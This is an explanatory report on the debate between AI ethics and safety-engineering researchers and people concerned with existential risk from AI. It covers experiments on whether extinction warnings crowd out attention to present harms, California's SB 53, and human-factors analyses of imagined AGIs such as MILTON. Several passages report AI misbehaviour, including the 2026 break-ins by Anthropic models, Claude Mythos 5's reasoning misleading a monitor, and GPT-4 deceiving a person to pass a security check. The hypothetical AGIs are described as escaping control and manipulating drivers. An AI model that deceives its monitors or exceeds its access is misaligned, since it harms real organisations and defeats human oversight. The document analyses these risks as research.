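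Their point about who sets the limit is a good one, since a company that sells a system has a conflict of interest in deciding how many deaths are acceptable. It is less clear that fear of extinction has lowered standards. Khlaaf and West treat that fear and the supposed arms race with China as parts of the same excuse, but many of the people most afraid of extinction want to slow the race down. The Future of Life Institute, for example, asked for a pause in 2023. The paper also quotes US Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and West think that talk of alignment made this easier to say by detaching the word "safety" from things like reliable power plants, but Vance may simply have disliked regulation.

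Numerical limits are also harder to apply to AI than to a valve. Leveson's criticism of risk assessment applies here, because software can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident. Khlaaf and West could reply that nobody should use a system where lives are at stake unless it can be shown to meet the limit.

The risk of extinction from AI was back in the news in September 2026. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), the coverage began when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

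Khlaaf responded in several interviews. In remarks to Nature quoted by the AI Now Institute, she called the threat of extinction "fear-mongering" and said she was much more concerned about AI's low reliability in uses where lives are at stake. She told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

That is a reasonable objection to a bare percentage like Hubinger's. But researchers can test parts of the argument for a takeover, such as whether a model deceives the people monitoring it or continues when it has evidence that it is doing harm. Anthropic tested the second when it restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack. Proof of the final step would come too late for the warning to be useful.

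### When does one worry crowd out another?

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, treats the dispute as one between two fields. AI ethics deals mostly with the effects of existing systems, such as bias and loss of privacy, and AI safety mostly with existential risk. Khlaaf's complaint is partly that AI safety has taken over the word "safety" from engineers like her. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says that his own sympathies are with AI safety. He found that accusations of taking all the attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each field to accuse the other.

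He points out that the effect could go either way. If the two fields share a fixed amount of attention or money, whatever one gains, the other loses. But alarm about extinction might make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, and some of the extra attention could go to present harm.

Suppose a regulator has 100 staff working on AI, all on present harm. If alarm about extinction leads it to move 20 of them to extreme risks, 80 are left on present harm. If the alarm instead persuades the government to pay for 150 staff, and 40 of them work on extreme risks, 110 work on present harm. The number working on present harm rises whenever the total grows by more than the number assigned to extreme risks.

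Häggström cites two early studies that found no sign that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics in 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and two widely reported open letters about AI risk. Most showed a substantial increase, although many other developments in AI that year may have contributed. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics. Häggström considers neither study conclusive.

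### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have since tested the public's reaction on a much larger scale. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

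One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

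The headlines about existential risk did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. This is what happened to those ratings:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
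| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

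A P value is the chance of getting a result at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because testing many hypotheses will produce a few impressive results by luck alone. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Only one change, an increase in concern, met that standard.

The one fall, in the second experiment, narrowly missed the standard. It would have been some evidence of distraction, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group there also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

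The experiments have limits. People could rate both kinds of risk highly, so these ratings did not force them to choose. They answered after reading five headlines, not after years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also decided what everyone read, whereas news editors have to choose which stories to run. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a faulty benefits system, readers may hear less about the faulty system even though the extinction story has not made them care less about it.

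Hoes drew a more cautious conclusion than the paper's title suggests. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not moved the public to sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They cite evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction may not distract the public much, and people who fear an AI takeover would have good reason to talk about present harm as well.

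### Regulators' time

Talk of extinction is more likely to draw attention away from present harm among officials than among the public, because officials have limited hours to divide between subjects. The Zurich experiments did not include officials, so they can't show whether warnings of extinction change what a regulator works on.

The other evidence consists mostly of opinions and examples. Angwin pointed to Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and to a report that people with doomer views were leading the government's AI task force. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* says the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and other immediate problems. That warning doesn't show that policymakers have been distracted. To find out, someone would have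 to compare how regulators spent their time before and after extinction became a prominent subject, or identify work on present harm that they dropped.

Policymakers' interest in extinction has also come and gone. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, from the journalist's newsletter Obsolete, describes interviews with 20 people in AI safety and governance, who were asked whether they were frustrated that policymakers no longer seemed to heed their warnings. It would be worth checking whether officials did more about present harm in periods like that one, as we would expect if concern about extinction had been distracting them.

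A remark from Khlaaf's own institute is a reason to doubt that extinction and present harm always compete for attention. During the alarm of September 2026, its co-executive director, Amba Kak, said the news about AI safety had opened "a really important policy opportunity". The news was about real break-ins as well as extinction, so her remark doesn't show that extinction warnings help. But it fits Häggström's suggestion that alarm can increase the total amount of attention.

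Khlaaf has also explained official neglect differently. When Weihe asked why people did not take AI's risks more seriously, Khlaaf said policymakers did not understand how unreliable AI was, and she blamed hype. This is close to Cummings's view of hype as a hazard, and hype would remain a problem even if nobody mentioned extinction.

### Research money

Kasirzadeh and her colleague Balint Gyevnar examined 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The others covered engineering problems and cybersecurity, and about two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a practical way to reduce a risk.

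This counts against the idea that extinction had taken over published research on AI safety. But the number of papers doesn't measure funding, since one large grant may produce fewer papers than several small ones. The review would also have missed work on company websites and in preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears, and it doesn't cover the three years since.

Researchers' conversations may give a different impression from their papers. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a keynote speech in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that researchers were focusing too much on AGI. When someone objected that everyone already knew about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction, she replied, "I don't really see these discussions."

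Some of the money for AI safety pays for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Whether this takes anything from work on present harm depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. A donor who cares only about extinction would not have funded research on biased hiring software, but a government research agency might have.

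### Companies' motives

There is better evidence that AI companies try to shape the rules in their favour. West observed, in an article that the AI Now Institute republished, that OpenAI tends to ask for regulation of AGI, or of models above some threshold, which leaves out the products it already sells. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the biggest AI companies were setting up a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also pressing for industry-led safety standards.

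Khlaaf regards this as a conflict of interest. The AI Now Institute reprints her comment to The Intercept that letting companies report their own products' risks was a "subversion of democratic processes". In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender describes the companies' warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that takes attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers.

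However, not all companies act as if they welcome fear of extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump have attacked the AI safety movement as "doomers". Companies would have little reason to fund such attacks if the movement's warnings were good advertising for them. A company might still like vague warnings that make its products sound powerful and dislike campaigners who demand specific restrictions, but then those campaigners would not be serving its interests.

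Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so find it hard to make sense of a disaster that would kill everyone. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. Guesses about either side's motives do little to settle whether the danger is real, because people who profit from a warning can still be right.

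### Measures that serve both concerns

Häggström thinks the dispute depends mainly on whether existential risk is real. If it is a fantasy, any money spent on it is wasted, but if it is real, efforts to silence people who discuss it are dangerous. Still, he sees the fields that study present harm and existential risk as natural allies against people who want AI companies to race ahead without restrictions. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear "murderbots" later face the same obstacle because companies do not know how to control their AI.

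Kasirzadeh proposes measures that could help with both present harm and the risk of extinction. She wants compulsory testing of AI in safety-critical settings, a confidential database of incidents like the one aviation has for near misses, and independent bodies that audit models and try to reproduce companies' claims. People who disagree about the chance of extinction could support all of these.

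The 2026 break-ins show how incident reporting could serve both groups. The break-ins harmed real organisations, and the records of what the models did also matter to anyone worried about loss of control. An independent investigator with access to both companies' records might have connected the cases sooner than either company did.

People on both sides of this question also support independent audit. Khlaaf argued in Nature in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, argued in Fortune in August 2026 for verification by people outside the AI companies. They expected this work to become its own profession, with auditors and eventually insurers.

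Audits can address both present harm and extinction risk, but an auditor with only a month must choose which to look for. A test for racial bias in a hiring tool will not reveal whether a model hides its abilities from its developers. Kasirzadeh expects safety rules for AI to develop gradually, as aircraft inspections did. Gradual development works when people can survive failures and learn from them, but it was not enough for nuclear missiles.

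Khlaaf warns against putting too many risks under one heading. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to document what their models can do and to reduce "systemic risks", as Just Security explains. She told Weihe that this term covers both the safety of a system and social, financial and economic risks, even though they need very different remedies. Dobbe similarly complained that the first *International AI Safety Report* confused safety with reliability.

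### What does California's law cover?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is one of the first American laws about the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of its duties depend on that definition:

| Duty | Present harm, extreme risk or both? |
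|---|---|
| Large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Extreme risk |
| Large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Extreme risk |
| Developers report critical safety incidents to the state | Both, in part: a single injury can count if it results from loss of control of a model |
| Developers publish each new model's intended uses and restrictions | Both |
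| Developers do not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law | Mainly extreme risk |

None of these duties is aimed only at present harm. The rules on catastrophic risk usually wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave one person fatal medical advice, or a car like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg. Someone who looked only at SB 53 might conclude that attention to extreme risks had displaced attention to ordinary ones.

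American states have, however, legislated on both kinds of harm. Controlplane Labs, a blog on AI policy, lists SB 53 beside a Texas law that took effect the same day and prohibits intentionally discriminatory or harmful uses of AI. Colorado had also passed a law requiring impact assessments and consumer protections for high-risk systems. We can't tell from these laws what California would have done if nobody had warned of extinction.

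SB 53 gives more support to Khlaaf's complaint about who sets the standard. The law's threshold of fifty deaths determines which dangers it covers but sets no limit on how likely they may be. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous, but they choose those thresholds themselves. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as based on self-regulation. Under Starr's approach, the public would decide how much risk to accept before engineers tried to show that a system met that limit.

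## How far do human-factors and safety researchers agree about existential risk?

Human-factors and safety researchers disagree about existential risk, and the sceptics do not represent either profession as a whole. When ten human-factors researchers wrote about the dangers of AGI in 2023, six named existential threats. Cummings and Cooke were among the four who did not. Safety engineers disagree about whether computers can ever match human intelligence and whether existing safety standards still work for machines that use AI.

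### Ten researchers, three questions

*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, collects its ten authors' written answers to three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which human-factors concepts matter most in developing and running it, and how the discipline can help make it safe, ethical and usable. Unusually for a joint paper, they wrote independently, with an unenforced guideline of 500 words for all three answers. Salmon then collated the answers and wrote the introduction and summary. When the others reviewed the draft, they could make only minor changes to their answers, such as correcting typing errors, so the published paper keeps their disagreements.

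| Author | Existential threat listed in the paper's summary? | A main worry | Where they had studied AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Baber | Yes | The idea of aligning AGI with human values is mistaken | Defence, security |
| Catherine Burns | No | AGI picks up people's hatred and biases | Healthcare, transport |
| Tony Carden | Yes | AGI's values diverge from people's, or people misuse it | Workplace safety, transport, counterterrorism, healthcare, outdoor activities |
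| Nancy Cooke | No | People misuse it | Defence, search and rescue, cybersecurity, aviation, nuclear power |
| Missy Cummings | No | People trust narrow AI as if it were AGI | Transport, defence, healthcare |
| Peter Hancock | Yes | People lose autonomy as machines gain it | Transport, sport |
| Scott McLean | No | AGI sacrifices one goal to achieve another | Transport, sport, defence |
| Gemma Read | Yes | AGI decides that people are the problem | Transport, sport, defence |
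| Paul Salmon | Yes | A well-meant AGI makes people obsolete or miserable | Transport, defence, healthcare, sport |
| Neville Stanton | Yes | Countries compete to build a dominant AGI | Transport, defence, sport |

The six did not all mean the same thing. Baber's answer begins "If AGI presents existential risk to humanity", and he does not say whether he thinks it does. He criticises the usual remedy of aligning an AGI's values with human ones. He argues that this treats values as quantities for a machine to maximise, whereas people work out what is right in each situation by talking about it and living with the consequences.

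Stanton thought the danger would depend on how intelligent an AGI was and how many other systems it was connected to. An AGI with the intelligence of a mouse in a standalone machine might pose little risk. A superintelligence spread across connected systems could pose a very great risk to humanity, but even a superintelligence might be harmless in an unconnected machine.

Carden, Read and Salmon were more direct. Read wrote that an AGI asked to deal with climate change, war and hunger might decide, "probably correctly", that humans were the cause and remove most or all of them. She also feared the opposite, that AGI would look after people so well that they lost their sense of purpose. Salmon was most concerned that a catastrophe could happen even when an AGI was only trying to do what its designers built it to do.

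The experts were asked for the *main* risks, so the four who left out existential threats may still have thought such threats existed. Cooke came closest to ruling them out, because she thought AGI was impossible. McLean thought AGI might be possible and named a different danger.

In the summary, Salmon reported a "clear consensus" that AGI could pose a significant threat to human health and wellbeing, which is a much weaker claim than that it could cause extinction. In the introduction, he called the Future of Life Institute's letter proposing a six-month pause "a watershed moment in AI safety", and in his own answer he hoped the pause would give human-factors researchers time to get involved. Cummings, his co-author, wrote in IEEE Spectrum the same year that calling for a pause was irresponsible, so her name on the joint paper is poor evidence of her views beyond her own answers.

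The paper shows that some established human-factors researchers take existential risk seriously, but six out of ten invited authors naming an existential threat can't show how common that view is. Even if Salmon had chosen the ten at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the profession naming such a threat would run from about 26% to 88%. The choice was not random, and seven of the ten, including Salmon himself, had already written about AGI together in various combinations. Six of those seven named existential threats, and none of the other three, Burns, Cooke and Cummings, did.

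### Hancock's autonomy paradox

Hancock gave the gloomiest answer. He described an "autonomy paradox", in which companies promote AGI as a way to give people more autonomy, but people lose autonomy as machines gain it. A commuter in a self-driving car, for example, is free to read or sleep on the way to work, but depends on the car's software to choose the route and on its maker to keep the service running. Hancock saw the paradox as a general tendency and did not think that people lose an equal amount of autonomy every time machines gain some.

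He wrote that the threat was existential at least for the independence of individual human beings. People could lose that independence without dying out, though a permanent and drastic loss might still count as an existential catastrophe. They could also lose it without any machine seeking control, by handing over one decision after another.

Hancock went further and said that AGI would tend to express "ever greater levels of the will to power". He expected it to develop its own behaviour within the limits people set while also working to loosen them. Critics could object that this attributes human ambition to software. Instrumental convergence would be a better basis for his prediction, because it explains why a system might resist limits without assuming that the system wants power for its own sake.

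He doubted that his own discipline could do much about this. He argued that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps them make money and drop it as soon as it seems to threaten their returns. Even when human-factors research gets into professional standards, it does so slowly, and AI developers will not wait for it. He expected the field to remain a "laudable, logical, but little-felt influence".

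Uber's history fits his complaint about money. The company took the second employee out of its test cars, which let it run more of them, and put that person back only after a car had killed Elaine Herzberg. Decades of research on attention had not changed the company's behaviour before then. Waiting for an accident to prompt changes would not work if nobody survived it.

Hancock exaggerated the speed when he wrote that an AGI would probably win any contest over its limits, perhaps in attoseconds. An attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second, and a typical processor takes hundreds of millions of them to complete a single step. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 took hours, which is still far less time than a committee needs to write a standard.

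His colleagues were more hopeful about the discipline, but several thought it would have to change. Read expected many traditional concepts to become redundant, since a superintelligent AGI would probably design its own controls and displays. McLean said that most human-factors methods are slow to apply and describe a system at a single moment, while an AGI might keep changing. He also doubted that methods based on a hierarchy of control, such as Leveson's STAMP, would suit systems organised more like networks. Burns worried that the field was "already behind and not part of the conversation". She wanted its students to take courses in machine learning and its researchers to publish in computer science journals. Salmon thought AI safety researchers did not fully understand what his field could offer.

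### Does learning lead to self-awareness?

Hancock had made his case at greater length in *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions*, which the journal Human-Computer Interaction published with several commentaries. One was by Salmon, who had worked for more than twenty years on subjects such as road and rail safety, aviation, defence and sport. In *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, the social scientist Kieslich (2021) summarised Hancock as arguing that machines may soon become truly independent, and that people should prepare because this offers great benefits but also "serious, even existential threats". Kieslich agreed that the growth of AI was unstoppable. He left aside whether machines would surpass human intelligence, and warned that public opinion could go wrong through inflated hopes or excessive fears.

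Richard Harper, who directs the Institute for Social Futures at Lancaster University, disagreed much more sharply in *The Intentions of Washing Machines*. He took Hancock's central claim to be that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware. He knew of no human-factors research that supported this and noted that Hancock cited none. He thought Hancock had borrowed the idea from AI researchers.

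To test Hancock's suggestion that the machines he described were "like us," Harper imagined a self-aware washing machine. Self-aware people know what they intend to do and can decide against it, so a self-aware washing machine should be able to say, "I will not do the washing!" It might prefer to be a search engine or do the vacuuming. Harper admitted that this was getting silly but said that Hancock's claim led there. If Hancock's machines could not refuse their work and walk away, they were not like us in that sense.

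Harper is right that learning to do a task better does not imply self-awareness. But the usual argument that AI could take over does not depend on the system being conscious, so his objection does not refute it. A capable enough system might disable its off switch without reflecting on its own intentions.

He also argued that modern AI succeeds because each system keeps to one kind of task. Search engines answer search queries, for example, and Siri does not drive the car. He predicted that general versions of such systems would fail, as the AI of earlier decades had. This prediction has held up poorly, since within a few years a single language model could do many different kinds of work. Language models also refuse some requests, but they do so because developers train them to, and the refusals need not reflect a preference for other tasks.

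### From vague dangers to an imaginary aircraft

Salmon and his colleagues have also tried to study AGI with the methods they use on roads and railways. They began with a literature review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), for which they searched three databases for peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject. From 136 results, and the reference lists of the most relevant papers, they found only 16 that met their criteria. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of model, two assessed existing laws or risk standards, and one was a survey of public perceptions.

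They sorted the risks into six categories:

- AGI escapes the control of its owners or managers.
- People give it unsafe goals, or it develops them.
- Developers racing to be first build an unsafe AGI.
- It has poor ethics, morals or values.
- Existing laws and risk management cannot cope with it.
- It threatens humanity as a whole.

The six risks overlap, because one of them, a threat to humanity, could result from any of the other five. McLean and colleagues were more concerned that only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do. Analysts usually need to know a system's tasks and goals to work out how it might cause harm. The review also found nothing on AGI in weapons, although nine of the 45 AGI projects in an earlier survey had military connections.

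The review assumes that AGI will arrive, so it can't reassure or alarm anyone who doubts that it will. It also excludes books, preprints and conference papers, while acknowledging that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. Its count of sixteen articles therefore shows how little had appeared in journals by August 2020, but is a poor measure of how much people had thought about the problem.

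The group responded to vague descriptions by working with specific imaginary systems. Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, started with Prometheus, an AGI imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. They considered how 15 categories of human-factors method could help in designing it and concluded that all 15 could contribute, although some would need extending. Researchers who have spent their careers using these methods might be expected to reach that conclusion, which is more about the usefulness of the methods than about how dangerous AGI would be.

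The next system was an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, used Work Domain Analysis–Broken Nodes. In this method, analysts map the system from its overall purposes and values down to its physical parts, then "break" items on the map and ask what could happen as a result. The team found that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other values, or became so intelligent that people could no longer manage it, rather than when the aircraft performed badly. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023), in *Summoning the demon?*, reported the same finding after applying three methods.

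In a later journal article, *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues divided the aircraft's risks into five groups: poor performance, misaligned goals, superintelligence, too much control and "enfeeblement". They thought that existing defence procedures could deal with most of the performance problems, but that misaligned goals and superintelligence were new to conventional safety management and would require new controls for the AGI, its developers and the organisations around it.

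Cummings's position and that of Salmon's group look opposed, but both could be right, with Cummings's dangers coming first and Salmon's later. Cummings wants to keep generative AI out of weapons because existing systems perform badly. Salmon's group assumed that its aircraft had an AGI, which by definition would have fewer problems with competence.

### MILTON, an AGI that runs the roads

The group's study of road transport is the clearest example of how these analyses work. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined an AGI called MILTON that would manage one Australian state's roads in about 2050. Its goals would be to make the roads safer, more efficient, and environmentally and economically sustainable. It would control driverless cars, electronic signs and surveillance systems, but people would still drive some cars. A team of technicians,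 programmers and computer scientists would supervise it.

The researchers held three online workshops to work out what MILTON would do. Six of them then spent two days drawing three networks, one each for the tasks involved in running the roads, the 33 "agents" (people, organisations and machines) that would take part, and the information they would use. Finally, they broke the links between tasks and between agents, asking each time what could happen if a particular piece of information did not get through.

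For example, if people driving their own cars did not hear about congestion, they could not plan efficient journeys. If MILTON's supervisors did not receive its plans, they would not know what it was about to do and might lose control of it. If MILTON's programmed objectives did not reach the part of the system that carried them out, it might choose its own.

The researchers identified 363 risks, most of them involving everyday information such as traffic, hazards and road conditions. They also saw a less obvious danger in the network's structure. MILTON would have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so it would have to influence them through social media, news outlets and phone apps. McLean and colleagues suggested it might use the same channels to get fallible human drivers off the road, by publicising their poor safety record, lobbying governments to restrict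 them, or persuading insurers to raise their premiums.

### What can an imaginary system show?

The figure of 363 measures how detailed the analysis was. A map with twice as many links would probably have produced many more risks without making MILTON more dangerous. The method also doesn't estimate how likely each risk is, so a traffic jam and an escape from human control each count once.

The results also depend on what the analysts already believed. They drew on their own literature review, in which escape from human control was already the first category. Breaking a link can show what might happen if supervisors did not know MILTON's plans, but not that MILTON would want to hide them. For that, the researchers relied on the theory of instrumental convergence and on an incident in which GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired to get a person to help it past an online security check. Because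 the analysis relies on the theory, someone who rejects the theory has no reason to change their mind when MILTON seems to confirm it.

Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues explain that no such system is under development, so they had no experts on it to ask. But they could have shown parts of the analysis to traffic managers or AI developers, who would know whether those parts were realistic.

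Imaginary systems are more useful for finding out what real ones would need. The MILTON study makes a good case that supervisors must be able to see an AGI's plans, its simulations and what it is aware of. Engineers can act on that while the design is still easy to change, whether or not they expect a takeover.

The 2026 break-ins suggest that the recommendation doesn't go far enough. In the MILTON study, the danger comes from information that fails to arrive. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor received Claude Mythos 5's reasoning, but the reasoning was wrong and misled the monitor. A fuller analysis would have to cover what happens when each piece of information arrives but is false. McLean and colleagues also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet and recommended that others study them. Claude reached real organisations through an internet connection that nobody had intended.

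### Safety engineers on both sides

Some safety engineers have made existential risk their main concern. Simon Mylius, who applied Leveson's STPA to AI agents, spent 13 years integrating safety-critical systems in hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles. In a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Simon Mylius*, he says he cares about "AI existential safety" because time to build strong institutions is running out. He considers safety engineering's methods mature and proven, but says they are largely missing from the development of the most advanced AI.

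John McDermid, who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, takes a broader view than Ladkin, who defined safety by harm to people, property or the environment. McDermid attended the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025) described safety "in all its forms" as a global challenge and named privacy as a key concern. If safety engineers can't agree on whether privacy belongs to their subject, they will also find it hard to agree on how much attention the subject should give to existential risk.

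Members of a mailing list for system-safety specialists can disagree widely about AI itself. In June 2023 Les Chambers, an Australian engineer who had worked on computer control of chemical reactors in the 1970s, told the list that AI was a major turning point in the evolution of intelligence. He expected it to overrun the bodies that regulate safety-critical software and make them redundant.

Another member, who signed as Steve, replied that a computer could never have human intelligence. His argument had three steps:

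1. A computer's output follows entirely from its program, its data and its internal state.
2. Human intelligence is not deterministic in this way.
3. Therefore, no computer can be intelligent as people are.

He gave the invention of calculus as an example of a creative leap that no computer could make. He wanted to counter the hype about AI research, not to stop the research itself.

In *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, Chambers (2023) asked Steve for proof and for a definition of intelligence. That was a fair request, since nobody has shown that human thought is free of deterministic rules. Even if it were, a machine might get the same results by following rules. AI running on digital computers has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which makes the limit Steve claimed much harder to defend. But Chambers offered little proof himself. He called his view a "gut feeling"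 and said he had faith that AGI could emerge from another cosmic accident, like the one that produced humans.

Chambers also cited an IEEE Spectrum vote by 22 AI experts on whether the success of GPT-4 and similar models was a sign that AGI was likely. Eight said yes, 13 said no and one said maybe. The vote doesn't measure opinion among safety engineers, which is Chambers's own profession.

Bertrand Ricque, a safety specialist at the French aerospace company Safran, was more interested in error rates than in the future of intelligence. He explained that engineers traditionally justify a safety-critical machine either by identifying every state that could lead to a loss and making those states sufficiently improbable, or by keeping a person in control who can overrule the machine. He argued that machine learning rules out the first approach, because no set of training examples can cover the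 nearly infinite situations a machine might meet.

The best performance Ricque had seen in cars was about one error in 300. He suggested waiting for a rate between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million, a 330- to 330,000-fold improvement, before discussing whether to accept it. Chambers called this "discuss later" attitude foolish. Ricque's advice makes sense for a company deciding whether to install a component, because the company can refuse, but it makes less sense for a danger that other companies may create in the meantime.

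### Should engineers throw out the old standards?

By 2025 the argument on the list had moved to what safety engineers should do about AI already in vehicles. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety of self-driving cars, had criticised a talk that promoted new ways to assess safety-critical software. He admitted that engineers struggle to explain rigorously why the old methods work. But he said they had learned the lessons behind those methods "the hard way over decades", and he did not want to discard them and spend more decades learning from accidents.

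Chambers (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, said that functional safety standards worked because customers wrote them into contracts worth millions, so companies had to do what the textbooks had always recommended to get paid. But he thought that when AI is part of a control system, the standards do not apply and "need to be binned". IEC 61508, a major standard, assumes that engineers can write complete and unambiguous requirements and then test the machine against them, whereas Tesla's requirements, according to Chambers, amount to thousands of hours of video.

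Chambers couldn't imagine a credible safety case for such a car. The only practical solution he saw was to have one AI check another, but then he asked what would check the second AI. Bainbridge had earlier asked the same question about alarms, and Chambers left it for the next generation of engineers.

Neither man was writing about extinction, but their disagreement matters here because both sides of the wider debate appeal to the profession's experience. Khlaaf wants AI to meet the standards that already govern nuclear plants and aircraft, and Mylius wants to adapt established methods to the most advanced models. If Chambers is right, much of that experience depends on engineers being able to specify what a machine should do, and they can't yet do that for a neural network. That would be a strong reason to keep AI out of safety-critical jobs, as Cummings recommends for weapons. It would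 also mean that people who fear a misaligned AI can't rely on existing standards to detect one.

### What explains the split?

Different views on whether AGI is possible explain some of the disagreement. Cooke thinks nobody can build AGI, so she has no reason to fear it, and Cummings doubts that current methods will lead to it. But this doesn't explain Stanton's or McLean's position. Stanton noted that predictions of AGI's arrival ranged from 50 years to never, yet he still identified a threat to humanity. McLean had come to think AGI might be possible, though a long way off, and he worried mainly about conflicts between its goals.

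The fields they work in explain their disagreement even less. When the ten authors listed where they had studied AI, Cummings, who is a sceptic, gave transport, defence and healthcare. Salmon, who fears for humanity's future, gave the same three and added sport.

The researchers differ more clearly in the evidence they accept. Cummings argues from crash reports, simulator studies and tests of particular products. Khlaaf says that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Salmon's group is willing to analyse a machine that does not exist because it thinks waiting for the first one could be too late. Safety specialists have long used both approaches, one to investigate crashes and the other to analyse the hazards of nuclear missiles.

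This may be partly a result of the split as well as a cause, because someone who is sure that AGI is impossible will see little point in doing a hazard analysis of it. Personal connections could matter too, since researchers who work together tend to read the same books and persuade each other. Salmon's collaborators probably didn't reach their views entirely separately.

A survey could help separate these explanations if it asked whether AGI is possible, how soon it might arrive, whether it might resist control, and how much attention that possibility deserves compared with present harm. Asking only for the main risks of AGI would not be enough. Cummings and Salmon might disagree about only some of these questions. Asking the original ten again would also be useful, because they answered three years before the break-ins of 2026 and at least one of them is open to changing his mind. McLean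 had been sceptical that anyone could build an AGI until he saw what the chatbots of 2023 could do.
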